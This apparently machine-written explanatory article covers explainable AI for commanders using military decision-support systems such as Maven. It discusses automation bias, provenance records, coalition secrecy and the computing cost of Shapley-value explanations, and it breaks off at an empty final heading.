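# Explainable AI for human–AI teams making time-critical military decisions across several domains

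## Military decisions across domains and the advice AI gives

Explainable AI is the study of how to give people reasons for an AI system's output. In a military headquarters, those people are commanders and their staffs, and the output is usually an assessment of what is happening or a proposal for what to do. A decision-support system is software that produces such assessments or proposals and leaves the decision to a person. Its explanation module produces and presents the reasons, and the rationale is the short statement of reasons shown to the person who decides. The module and the rationale matter most when that person has minutes to accept or reject the output and no time to redo the analysis by hand.

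### Operations in several domains at once

A multi-domain operation coordinates military actions on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace and in the electromagnetic spectrum (the range of radio, radar and similar signals). Official definitions differ slightly. NATO counts five domains, leaving out the spectrum. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Multi-Domain Operations and Digital Transformation* (2025) adds coordination with non-military activities and sets the aim of "converging effects at the speed of relevance". The US Army's field manual, quoted in Jock's *Outthinking Adversaries* (2025), emphasizes combining Army and joint forces to defeat an enemy. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study for the US Air Force's research laboratory, includes both the information domain and the electromagnetic spectrum.

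Military decision-makers often get evidence about an event in one domain from another domain. NATO Allied Command Transformation gives the example of a commander who needs a positive identification before acting and gets it from a commercial satellite company.

A commander, such as the captain of a warship, has the authority to act and is responsible for the result. Operators run particular sensors or consoles and report what they see. Analysts compare reports, judge what they mean and pass an assessment up the chain of command. In a small crew, one person may do two of these jobs.

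All of them have more material than they can read. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports the estimate. It also quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, as saying that before such software, staff spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent assembling it. Cukor was giving an impression, not a measurement, and has an interest in showing that the software helped, but the complaint is common.

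The volume of information is harder to handle because commanders often do not know their sources well. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) describes coalition operations in which decision-makers without technical training rely on sensors they have barely used before, such as a city's street cameras. An officer who has used one type of radar for ten years has learned when to doubt it, but lacks that experience with an ally's sensor or a notice from a cyber unit.

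The enemy makes both problems worse. Preece and Cerutti write that adversaries try to slow their opponents' recognition, decisions and actions, and use deceptive techniques to defeat algorithms. Even without deception, the data are noisy and incomplete, and developers have few real examples to train models on. A report that conflicts with other information may therefore result from a fault, a misunderstanding or deliberate deception, and the deadline is the same in each case. The main argument for using AI is that military planners want forces to combine capabilities across domains at a "speed and scale that exceeds human cognitive abilities".

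An example from the same paper shows how a single source can mislead. Software monitoring a marketplace through street cameras detects what looks like an outbreak of violence. It then retrieves recent sound recordings from the same place, which contain rhythmic chanting. The apparent violence is a dance ritual specific to the region. In one version, the software lacks the training data to recognize the ritual and refers the scene to a person who knows the local culture.

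### What a decision-support system does: Maven

AI decision-support systems are separate from weapons that select or engage targets by themselves and far more ordinary, though public debate about military AI often focuses on the weapons. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by an international relations scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer, places decision-support systems "at the heart of most modern militaries", in intelligence, planning, logistics and administration.

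The US Maven Smart System is an example already in use, and a fair amount of information about it is now public. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it and has been the main contractor since.

According to CSIS, Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents into one map display. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around anything that may be of interest. Analysts confirm or correct the labels. An algorithm can then propose and rank the units available to respond to a chosen object, based on constraints such as time, distance and fuel. A user picks one, gives the order and follows the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief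 digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take "about eight or nine systems"; by September the number was "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

Fusion, in the strict sense, means combining reports from several sources into one assessment. Showing all the sources on one map does not do this, because if two feeds disagree, the map shows the analyst the disagreement without resolving it. Large language models, a more recent addition, go further. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action, which are candidate plans put to a commander.

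Maven's users may want to know why the software drew a particular box, ranked one unit above another, or inferred an adversary's intent in a certain way. These questions need different kinds of answers. CSIS describes in some detail what users see and do, but not whether or how Maven shows them the reasons behind a label or a ranking.

Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly, especially since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes two Pentagon officials, Stanley and Deputy Undersecretary James Mazol, who provided most of the recent figures. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a slightly different time span for the last of these figures.

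| Measure | Figure | When | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources feeding Maven at US Central Command | 179 | 2024 | Manson, relayed by CSIS |
| Users | more than 20,000 | May 2025 | CSIS, from earlier reports |
| Users | about 50,000 | January 2026 | Mazol, quoted by Harper |
| Users | more than 100,000 | September 2026 | Mazol, quoted by Harper |
| Targets struck with Maven's help | more than 1,000 | first 24 hours of the war | CSIS; *The Washington Post*, relayed by Georgia Tech, credits AI more generally |
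| Targets struck with Maven's help | 13,000 | first 38 days (Stanley) or first month (O'Connor) | Stanley, quoted by Harper; O'Connor |

Maven is also spreading beyond intelligence work and beyond the United States. Stanley has described uses in logistics, force readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Wider licensing for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and Poland signed a contract for the system in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Stanley's office has become the Super Intelligence Office (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

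The figures in the table count users, inputs and strikes, not how often Maven's labels or rankings were right. The best-known evidence of efficiency doesn't measure accuracy either. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review the material is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. The public figures are not enough to show which view is right, and the Pentagon has yet to publish its inquiry into a strike on a school in the city of Minab on the first day of the war.

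In the same article, Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, says from experience that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this type of error if it merely copies existing tasks. Explanation is directly relevant because people can challenge an assumption only after seeing it.

### Explanation, teams and reliance

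An explanation here answers the question of why the software produced one output and not another. The National Academies define explainability as the ability to provide explanations that are "satisfactory, accurate, and efficient". Much of the difficulty of explainable AI is that these qualities can conflict. A fluent explanation may satisfy a tired officer but misdescribe what the software did, while a full and accurate account of a neural network's calculation would take far longer to read than any deadline allows.

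In a human–AI team, people and software carry out interdependent parts of one task. The National Academies use a definition of a team that does not require every member to be human. The argument for combining people and machines is that they have different strengths. According to Preece and Cerutti, machines can handle large volumes of data, while people have broad background knowledge and a sense of social context. The members do not have equal standing, because the software has no rank and cannot be held accountable for a decision.

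The team needs situation awareness to make good decisions. The standard definition, which the National Academies take from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. For example, a radar operator may notice an aircraft, realise that it has left the usual air route, and work out where it will be in two minutes. Automation can weaken all three levels. People who oversee a system are slower to notice and understand a problem than people who do the task themselves.

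The most direct danger is that people repeat the machine's mistakes. People tend to do better when a decision-support system gives correct advice, but the National Academies report that they are more likely to make an error when the system's advice contains it. The cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of it: errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

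The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is stricter than having the correct level of trust overall. An officer who knows that a system is right nine times in ten, and therefore follows it nine times in ten, may still reject its advice on an occasion when it is right. A better system does not remove the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An explanation module is useful if it helps people tell good advice from bad in each case.

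It can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. O'Connor recalls investigations that attributed the disaster to human error by overwhelmed personnel. These descriptions may both be true, but they suggest different remedies. A reason to believe the output might have helped a crew that distrusted it, but a crew already overwhelmed with information could have missed any additional text.

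The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, began a programme called Explainable AI in 2017 to develop machine-learning models whose outputs people could understand. The programme did much to spread the abbreviation XAI. Two years later Preece and Cerutti, funded by the US Army and the British defence ministry, applied the idea to multi-domain operations. They called for software that could both give people explanations and take in what people told it, and they proposed a layered record from which different users would draw different explanations. The National Academies' study followed in 2022, after an eleven-member committee had reviewed the research on people working with AI. The technical weaknesses it lists, such as poor object recognition in noisy conditions and trouble with natural language, are those of AI systems at the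 time. Its findings about people are less dated because they rest on some forty years of work on automation of every kind.

### An aircraft approaches a ship

In a hypothetical example, an unidentified aircraft is approaching a naval ship, and the captain has four minutes to judge whether it is civilian or military. If the captain mistakes an airliner for a military aircraft, the ship may fire on civilians. The opposite mistake may leave the crew open to attack.

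The ship's radar provides a track, a series of positions that shows the aircraft's heading and speed. Civilian and military aircraft can both fly such a course, so the track alone does not show which kind this is. A transponder, an onboard radio device that answers a signal with a code, has also sent a reply in the form a civil airliner uses. But an electronic-emissions report describes radar signals, received from the aircraft's direction, of a type that analysts associate with military aircraft.

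Then, with the four minutes already running, a cyber notice arrives. Someone has been faking transponder replies in the area.

The notice, which does not mention this aircraft, makes the transponder reply weaker evidence that the aircraft is civilian. It does not make the reply proof that the aircraft is not civilian, since a real airliner on the same route would send the same code. It has no bearing on the radar track or the emissions report. This is a fairly subtle adjustment to make under pressure, and the captain may never have dealt with such a notice before.

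The ship's decision-support system combines the reports and shows the captain an assessment, civilian or military, with a rationale. If the captain accepts an assessment that does not yet account for the notice, that is automation bias. A captain who reads the notice and then distrusts everything on the screen, including evidence the fakery cannot affect, is showing algorithm aversion.

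## Building the explanation module into the decision-support pipeline

The ship's captain needs to know whether the assessment on screen already accounts for the cyber notice. The explanation module can show this only if the rest of the system recorded which reports it used and when. Engineers therefore have to plan for explanation from the first sensor onwards, because nobody can later recover information the software has discarded.

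### What each stage has to save

A decision-support pipeline runs from sensor report through detection, fusion, prediction, proposal and display to decision. At every stage, the explanation module needs provenance, the record of where and when each piece of information originated and what people or software did to it.

SAPIENT, a British message standard for networks of sensors, suggests how much of this a working system can carry. The Ministry of Defence has adopted it for counter-drone systems and NATO is making it the basis of a recommendation, according to the government's guidance page, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*. *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) specifies the messages field by field. Every message begins with the time and the sender's identity, and all devices set their clocks by one server. Sensors also report their own condition,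 including signs of tampering and any loss of performance from rain. In the ship example, the cyber notice needs to give both the time it arrived and the period in which someone was faking replies, because the aircraft's transponder reply may fall outside that period.

At the detection stage, software turns a signal into a label. A SAPIENT detection report can include a confidence between 0 and 1 and a list of other possible labels, each with its own probability. Suppose the emissions software chose "military radar" at 0.6 over "weather radar" at 0.3. The rejected label is a reason for caution, but the captain won't see it if the software passes on only its first choice. The record should also name the model and its version, because an update can change the label given to the same signal. Haivision's *Monitoring VMTI Metadata*, a manual page for video software, describes a display that shows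 the algorithm's name and version along with its label and confidence.

The record breaks most easily at fusion, because the finished assessment may not show which reports it came from. In SAPIENT, a fused result can list the detections behind it, and each detection can list the fused results that used it. The module can use the first list to find the transponder reply behind the captain's assessment. As soon as the cyber notice arrives, it can use the second to find every assessment that relied on that reply and mark them as out of date. A full record would also include the weight of each report and any reports the fusion software left out.

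Prediction adds assumptions, such as that the aircraft will hold its heading, and the module should save them with the forecast. For a proposal, it should save the rejected options and the criteria for ranking them. Keeping these records becomes harder when several programs share the work. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces in which a coordinating agent splits a request among specialized agents, each with access to only part of the data. A human must then approve any recommendation that could affect weapons. To explain such a recommendation, the module would need a record of which agent answered each part of the request and what data it used.

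It is easy to forget to record the display and the decision. The assessment may change a second after the captain acts, so the record should include what was on the screen at that moment and what the captain chose.

Most of the SAPIENT fields useful for explanation are optional, so a valid message can omit the confidence, the alternative labels and the links between detections. The explanation module then has little more than identifiers, a place and a time. A navy that wants explanations would have to require those fields when it buys sensors.

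### One record for six kinds of recipient

People want different things from this record. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles and applies them to a military operation in which software helps recognize the person to be killed or captured.

| Role | Who holds it in the military example | What they want from an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Staff of the coalition's militaries and contractors | To find faults and improve the system |
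| Operator | Military analysts | To ask the system the right question and answer the commander's queries |
| Executor | The mission commander | To make a good decision |
| Decision-subject | The target, or whoever the system took for the target | To understand, challenge or escape the decision |
| Data-subject | Other people of interest and their associates | To know how their data affect the output |
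| Examiner | Members of a later tribunal | To reconstruct what the system put out, and why |

When a ship's crew makes a decision about an aircraft, the captain is the executor, the console crew are the operators, and the people aboard the aircraft are decision-subjects who will never see the explanation. Because an enemy could use a good explanation to avoid detection, Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving each role its own level of access.

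In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) proposed a single explanation object for everyone, which each recipient opens to the depth they need. Preece and Cerutti give it three layers. Traceability ties the explanation to the model's internal states, to show that the system followed its procedure correctly. Justification relates features of the input to the output in terms meaningful to a person, to show that the conclusion was right. Assurance refers to policy and to the agreed concepts of the field, to give people confidence that the system does the right thing. Each layer links to the one below it; without those links, a justification could be a plausible story composed after the fact.

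Their marketplace example, in which street cameras appear to show violence but sound recordings reveal a dance, needs all three layers. For traceability, the object holds the parts of the video and audio that most affected the result. One technique separates where in the picture the evidence lies from when it occurs, and so picks out the sudden "violent" movements. This layer alone would mislead an analyst, because the movements are real and the highlighting looks convincing. Preece and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias when an explanation contains no contrary cases. The justification layer adds that such movements together with rhythmic chanting mean a dance. The assurance layer shows that the system considered both a harmless and an aggressive reading, and how uncertain it remains.

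The justification layer works this way only if the software can make the inference. If a person with local knowledge recognizes the ritual instead, there is no machine reasoning to show, and the object should record that person's judgement as another source, with a name and a time.

Members of the same research programme later built part of what the marketplace case illustrated. *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020) describes SUE, an open-source map display used in two demonstrations with recordings from live exercises. When SUE shows a detected shooting, it highlights the gunman and not the passer-by, and indicates whether the picture or the sound contributed more to the detection. Experiments with human participants were still only planned.

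### Three designs and where they break

Engineers can use a model that people can read directly, attach a separate explainer to an opaque model, or combine neural networks with written rules.

A short set of rules needs no separate explanation because people can read the rules themselves. On the ship, one rule might be that a civil transponder reply is evidence that an aircraft is an airliner, unless a notice of faked replies covers the same place and time. The captain can read that rule and disagree with it. But Preece and colleagues report that full transparency is realistic only for small models, and no short set of rules can recognize a vehicle in a photograph. Rule sets also become unreadable as they grow. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s could print every step of their reasoning, but developers struggled to interpret the printouts, and users found them largely unintelligible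 because the software did not reason the way users did.

An attached explainer does not change the original model, so a force can add one to software it already owns. In cyber defence, *PROVEX* (2025) adds an explainer to KAIROS, a detector that looks for suspicious sequences in a record of computer activity. After an alert, the explainer analyses the flagged part of the record and explains both the whole period and individual events. This requires extra computation when the team is already working against a deadline.

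The more serious problem is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. Many attached explainers only approximate the model, and Preece and colleagues point out that the resulting explanations can look just like ones drawn from the model's inner workings. They add that many feature attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to the output, are unstable or unreliable. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, the page of a project with the US Air Force, states that "current explanation techniques tend to be untrustworthy".

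In a hybrid system, neural networks interpret images and sound, and explicit rules combine the results. In SUE, for example, networks detect simple events from single sensors, a program that reasons about time and probability joins them into complex events, and the user can inspect the reasoning. Another benefit, according to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), is that knowledge held in rules carries over to new situations and reduces retraining. However, *Augmented Vision-Language Models* (2025), a review of systems that combine image-and-text models with outside knowledge, finds that the symbolic parts are hard to design and maintain and can add delay.

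The hybrid can fail when the network passes a wrong label to the rules. If the network mislabels a weather radar as a military one, the rules will reason correctly from a false premise, and the user will see a chain of valid steps. The label therefore needs its own confidence and alternatives, which is another reason to save them at the detection stage. Even so, the hybrid looks like the best fit for the ship, because the cyber notice concerns one kind of evidence and a rule can apply it only to that evidence.

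Recent military architectures also tend to be hybrids, though few exist as software. Like the Brazilian design, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) is a proposal. It would combine rules with learned models at every stage from the first study of the battlefield to the evaluation afterwards. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) also proposes a design, in which a logic-based agent makes the decisions and neural networks handle only narrower jobs such as vision. Most working prototypes come from outside the command post. They include PROVEX and a chatbot presented in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025), which answers questions about a machine-learning result. The chatbot gives a language model the recorded data sources and the procedure that extracted the data, so a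 user can ask about one part of the result's history at a time.

### Weak links and small computers

The hazardous-environments design routes all system information to one central component, so the explainer has whatever information it may need. Military networks often cannot do this. Preece and Cerutti consider teams at the edge of a network, where soldiers and sensors are far from headquarters and have poor connections and little computing power.

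In SAPIENT, by contrast, sensors analyse their own data and send short summaries, with web links to any images. Marshall and colleagues expect the binary format introduced in the 2023 version to cut message size by about 60 per cent. Sending less data keeps the network usable, but the best evidence for an explanation, the image or recording itself, stays with the sensor. If the captain asks to see it while the connection is down, the module has only the summary. A module that loses its connection to the SAPIENT network tries again every ten seconds, which is a noticeable wait when the captain has four minutes.

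The module should send the reasons and their provenance with each assessment, and send bulky evidence only on request. It should also distinguish evidence that does not exist from evidence it cannot currently fetch. Running the AI locally also reduces dependence on the network, but the model and its explainer then have to share a small computer. Dantas (2026), in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, studied offline models with the help of volunteer military analysts.

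### Evidence that a partner may not see

Allies withhold some information from each other. *Fusing restricted information* (Jändel, Svenson and Johansson, 2017), from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, describes the usual rule that a fused result takes the strictest secrecy classification of any of its inputs. Many users therefore never receive the result and work from a picture that their own organization knows to be wrong. The paper proposes weakening the fusion model just enough that nobody can infer the secret information from its output.

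The order in which an engineer builds the model, filters out secrets and fuses the material matters. With two databases, eight orders are possible. If neither database reveals the secret alone but the two together do, only three of those orders work, and in all three, fusion comes before filtering. Explanations pose the same problem. Two reasons that an ally is allowed to read separately could together give away a source, so checking an explanation line by line is not enough.

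One way to handle the omission is to leave a visible gap. *ProvAbs* (Missier, Bryans and colleagues, 2014) presents a tool that does this for provenance records and demonstrates it on the exchange of intelligence. The owner of the record writes rules that give each item a sensitivity. The tool then replaces the items too sensitive for a given recipient with a single abstract one, without adding any connection that the original did not support. Sometimes it must replace harmless items as well to keep the record consistent. It reports the residual utility, which is the fraction of the harmless items' total value that survives. If those items are worth 10 in total and the tool replaces one worth 2, the residual utility is 0.8.

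Such markers are not foolproof. *An Analytical Survey of Provenance Sanitization* (2014) describes a scheme that puts a grey triangle in place of removed material. The scheme applies its policy to only part of the record, so a secret elsewhere in it can still be disclosed.

In the ship example, suppose the emissions report comes from an ally's secret receiver. The system's assessment is "military", but the captain is cleared to see only a radar track that fits either kind of aircraft and a civil transponder reply. The captain could reasonably conclude that the software is broken. A marker could show that one withheld source supports "military" and does not depend on the transponder, along with how old it is and which officer can see it. The captain still could not check the source, but would know that the visible reasons are incomplete and whom to ask.

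Sometimes even the marker reveals too much, as in Jändel and colleagues' example of a new sensor whose existence is secret. The safer course is then to leave the sensor out of both the rationale and the assessment that this captain receives. The assessment will be weaker, but its stated reasons will be the real ones. If the system used the sensor's data without disclosing it and listed the remaining reasons as though they were sufficient, the explanation would be false.

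A partner may also release evidence late. *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical drone whose position is secret and whose owner shares the video only after a delay. The paper sets out a plan for software agents to negotiate such terms. The module would then have to show how old the video is, since a delayed image of a moving aircraft can mislead anyone who takes it for live.

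### Telling the system what it does not know

Information also has to flow from people to the system, which Preece and Cerutti call tellability. Nobody is likely to retrain a neural network in the middle of a fast operation, so Braines and colleagues' tool, Cogni-Sketch, leaves the network unchanged and lets people add context to its output.

In the paper's example, a user connects a nightclub's camera to a network that learned to recognize everyday activities and sports. The network keeps reporting shot put and hammer throw, so the user marks both as regular for this camera, and programs later in the pipeline ignore them. Users can also define new events by drawing them. One drawing defines a bomb attack as a combination of simpler sounds, such as an explosion and a siren, within limits on time and place. The tool turns the drawing into logical rules that the machines can apply immediately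 and, with permission, share with allies.

The ship's cyber notice should be handled the same way. An officer could tell the system to treat civil transponder replies as weak evidence within the area and period the notice covers. The system would then show the captain a revised assessment that lists the officer's instruction among its reasons.

A correction can also be wrong, since telling the system to ignore "hammer throw" at the nightclub may hide a real attack that the network labels the same way. Every correction therefore needs the same provenance as a sensor report, including its author and time, plus a limit on where it applies and an expiry date. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army researchers enhance AI critical to Soldier-machine teamwork* (2020) called this two-way exchange promising but "limited in its current incarnation". Braines and colleagues were still planning to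 test whether it improves decisions, first with many online participants on simple tasks and then with fewer specialists, such as intelligence analysts.

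## Computing an explanation before the deadline

The explanation module can list the reports behind an assessment almost at once, because earlier stages of the pipeline have saved them. Working out how much each report counted takes longer. Few models store that figure, so the module has to remove inputs, run the model again and see how the output changes. It also has to remove inputs in combination, because if two sensors report the same thing, removing either one alone may not change the output, and both would look irrelevant.

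### The Shapley value and its cost

One remedy comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) applied the rule to the inputs of a model and named the resulting scores SHAP values. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect on the output across all combinations of the other inputs:

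$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr)$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *S* is a group of |*S*| inputs that leaves out input *i*. The term v(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are present, so the difference in parentheses is what input *i* adds to that group. The fraction gives every group size the same total weight.

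Suppose a model estimates the probability that an engine is faulty from its temperature and its vibration. The estimate is 0.50 with neither reading, 0.70 with temperature alone, 0.60 with vibration alone and 0.90 with both. Temperature adds 0.20 by itself and 0.30 when the model already has the vibration reading, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Vibration adds 0.10 by itself and 0.20 after temperature, for an average of 0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, the full rise from 0.50 to 0.90.

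An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of combinations. Twenty inputs have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, which take about 17 minutes to run at one millisecond each. Exact calculation is infeasible for images. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) divided each image into 196 patches, which have about 10⁵⁹ combinations.

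Four whole sources need only 16 runs, or 16 milliseconds. The ship's module can therefore calculate exact scores for the radar track, the transponder reply, the emissions report and the cyber notice, though it could never do so for every pixel or message field inside them. *groupShapley* (2021) treats groups of inputs as the players in the same way. Scoring each field separately and adding up the scores can give different answers, and it needs as many runs as the original field-by-field calculation. However, a score for a whole source does not show the captain which part of it mattered.

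An exact score also depends on what the software puts in place of a missing input. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes methods that all use Shapley's formula but give different scores. Some retrain the model without the input, some average over values the input might have had, and others substitute a fixed baseline. The choice matters for the transponder because an aircraft that does not reply is suspicious in itself. If the module used "no reply" to stand for "reply unknown", it would exaggerate how strongly the actual reply points to an airliner.

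Averaging also multiplies the number of runs. If the module fills each gap with values from 100 past records, 16 combinations take about 1,600 runs, or 1.6 seconds. The calculation for 20 inputs goes from 17 minutes to 29 hours.

### Sampling

When there are too many combinations of inputs to try them all, the module can try some at random. It puts the inputs in a random order, adds them one at a time, and records how the output changes at each step. It then averages each input's changes over many random orders. The error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

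Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured almost exactly this rate in *GRAIL*. Their method explains signals such as heart traces by scoring their named sections, because a single sample out of hundreds means nothing to a cardiologist. After 128 random orders, the sampling error was still about 14 per cent of the average score, although the ranking of the sections had nearly settled. Explaining one heart-trace channel took 2.4 seconds, but explaining three took 94 seconds, so computing time can rise steeply as channels are added.

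The number of random orders the module can sample in a fixed time depends on the speed of the model. Sampling one order of 20 inputs takes 21 model runs. In five seconds, the module can sample 238 orders if each run takes a millisecond, but only two if each run takes a tenth of a second. After two orders, the leading reason may be due to chance, and a captain who asked again could get a different one.

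Better sampling reduces the number of runs needed, but it doesn't always save time. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the results so far to choose which combination to try next, and it matched the accuracy of the strongest rival with as few as half the runs. Choosing also takes time, so the rival was still faster when each run took a hundredth of a second. ShapleyOG was faster at a tenth of a second per run, but the smallest budget in the main comparison, 256 runs, then takes over 25 seconds, which would suit a planning staff with an hour to spare better than a ship's captain.

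A short rationale gives only two or three reasons, so the module does not need accurate scores for every input. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) concentrates the runs on finding the few inputs that contribute most. This works less well when the last input on the list and the first one left off have nearly equal scores.

### Exact shortcuts for tree models

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. Random forests and XGBoost models combine many such trees. The TreeSHAP algorithm calculates exact Shapley values for these models by following the branches, without running the model on every combination of features. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), its running time grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and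 a depth of five, that is about 80,000 elementary steps, each requiring far less computation than a model run.

The time needed to compute an explanation depends heavily on the type of tree model. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, timed TreeSHAP on software that detects attacks on networks of connected devices. Explaining 5,000 cases took 1.5 seconds with XGBoost and 701 seconds with a random forest, although both models detected attacks well. A navy that chose the random forest for its lower rate of false alarms might not have time to explain the alarms.

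The explanations that took less computation were also less stable. Tolay changed the inputs slightly, without changing the model's prediction, and compared the five highest-scoring inputs before and after. Typically, all five stayed the same for the random forest, while one changed for XGBoost.

TreeSHAP has other weaknesses. Its two versions represent missing inputs differently and give different results whenever inputs are correlated, as readings from sensors tracking the same aircraft nearly always are. Very deep trees also cause numerical errors. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) found that the errors of one supposedly exact method grew with depth until its results were too inaccurate for its speed to matter.

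### Gradients and second networks

For a neural network, software can calculate the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input. This takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, repeats both passes at several points between a baseline and the real input. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), which concerns mobile-phone networks with control loops of 10 to 100 milliseconds, estimates the delay as the number of points multiplied by the time taken by one forward and backward pass. Sampling takes one forward pass per sample and usually needs many more passes.

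Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in an input, which can differ from the effect of losing that input, so they can rank the inputs wrongly. Menadjiev and colleagues removed parts of heart traces and checked how well each method's scores matched the change in the model's output, where a perfect match in rank would score 1. Their own method scored 0.83, integrated gradients 0.52 and a simpler gradient method 0.43. That test filled the gaps the same way their method does, which gave their method an advantage. With a cruder way of filling the gaps, integrated gradients scored slightly higher than their method, at 0.43 against 0.37. Gradients also fail at the written rules of a hybrid system, where an output can jump from one value to another.

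FastSHAP trains a second network that predicts the scores in a single pass. On tabular data, its accuracy matched that of sampling methods using 200 to 2,000 model runs. Almost all the computing time goes into training the second network beforehand, which took between two and a half and twelve hours for the image models. A force would have to repeat this training after any substantial change to the main model.

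Several later papers extend the idea. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) applies it to networks whose inputs are continuous fields, such as a temperature map. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) takes a related approach, replacing the model with a stand-in whose structure makes exact scores quick to calculate, and reports speeds 25 to 1,000 times those of sampling. The scores are exact for the stand-in but only approximate for the real model. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives a formula that separates sampling error from the error caused by the mismatch between the stand-in and the model. Taking more samples reduces only the sampling error.

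This kind of failure is hard to notice. Menadjiev and colleagues trained two fast networks to imitate their own slower method. On real heart traces, the better network scored 0.78 for faithfulness, close to the original method's 0.83. On artificial signals with little structure, it scored only 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the original, and the other network did about as well as chance or worse. In every case, each explanation's scores still added up exactly to the model's output because the software forces them to, so an engineer who used that sum as a check would have passed them all. Enemy deception poses the same risk because it will probably produce inputs unlike any in the training data.

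The table gives the time to compute one explanation. Jethani and colleagues used 2021 hardware, so the differences between their three rows matter more than the times.

| Method | Time for one explanation | What it explained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 27–65 s | Image classifiers | Jethani and colleagues |
| Gradient methods | 18–63 ms | The same classifiers | Jethani and colleagues |
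| Second network (FastSHAP) | 2.4 ms | The same classifiers | Jethani and colleagues |
| Sampling by named section | 2.7–12.5 s | Heart traces and artificial signals | Menadjiev and colleagues |
| Second networks that imitate it | 3–35 ms | The same signals | Menadjiev and colleagues |
| TreeSHAP | 3.3 ms (XGBoost), 126 ms (random forest) | Network traffic | Tolay |
| TreeSHAP | 27–1,707 ms | Large tree models that classify text | *QuadraSHAP* |

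### Preparing explanations and refining them

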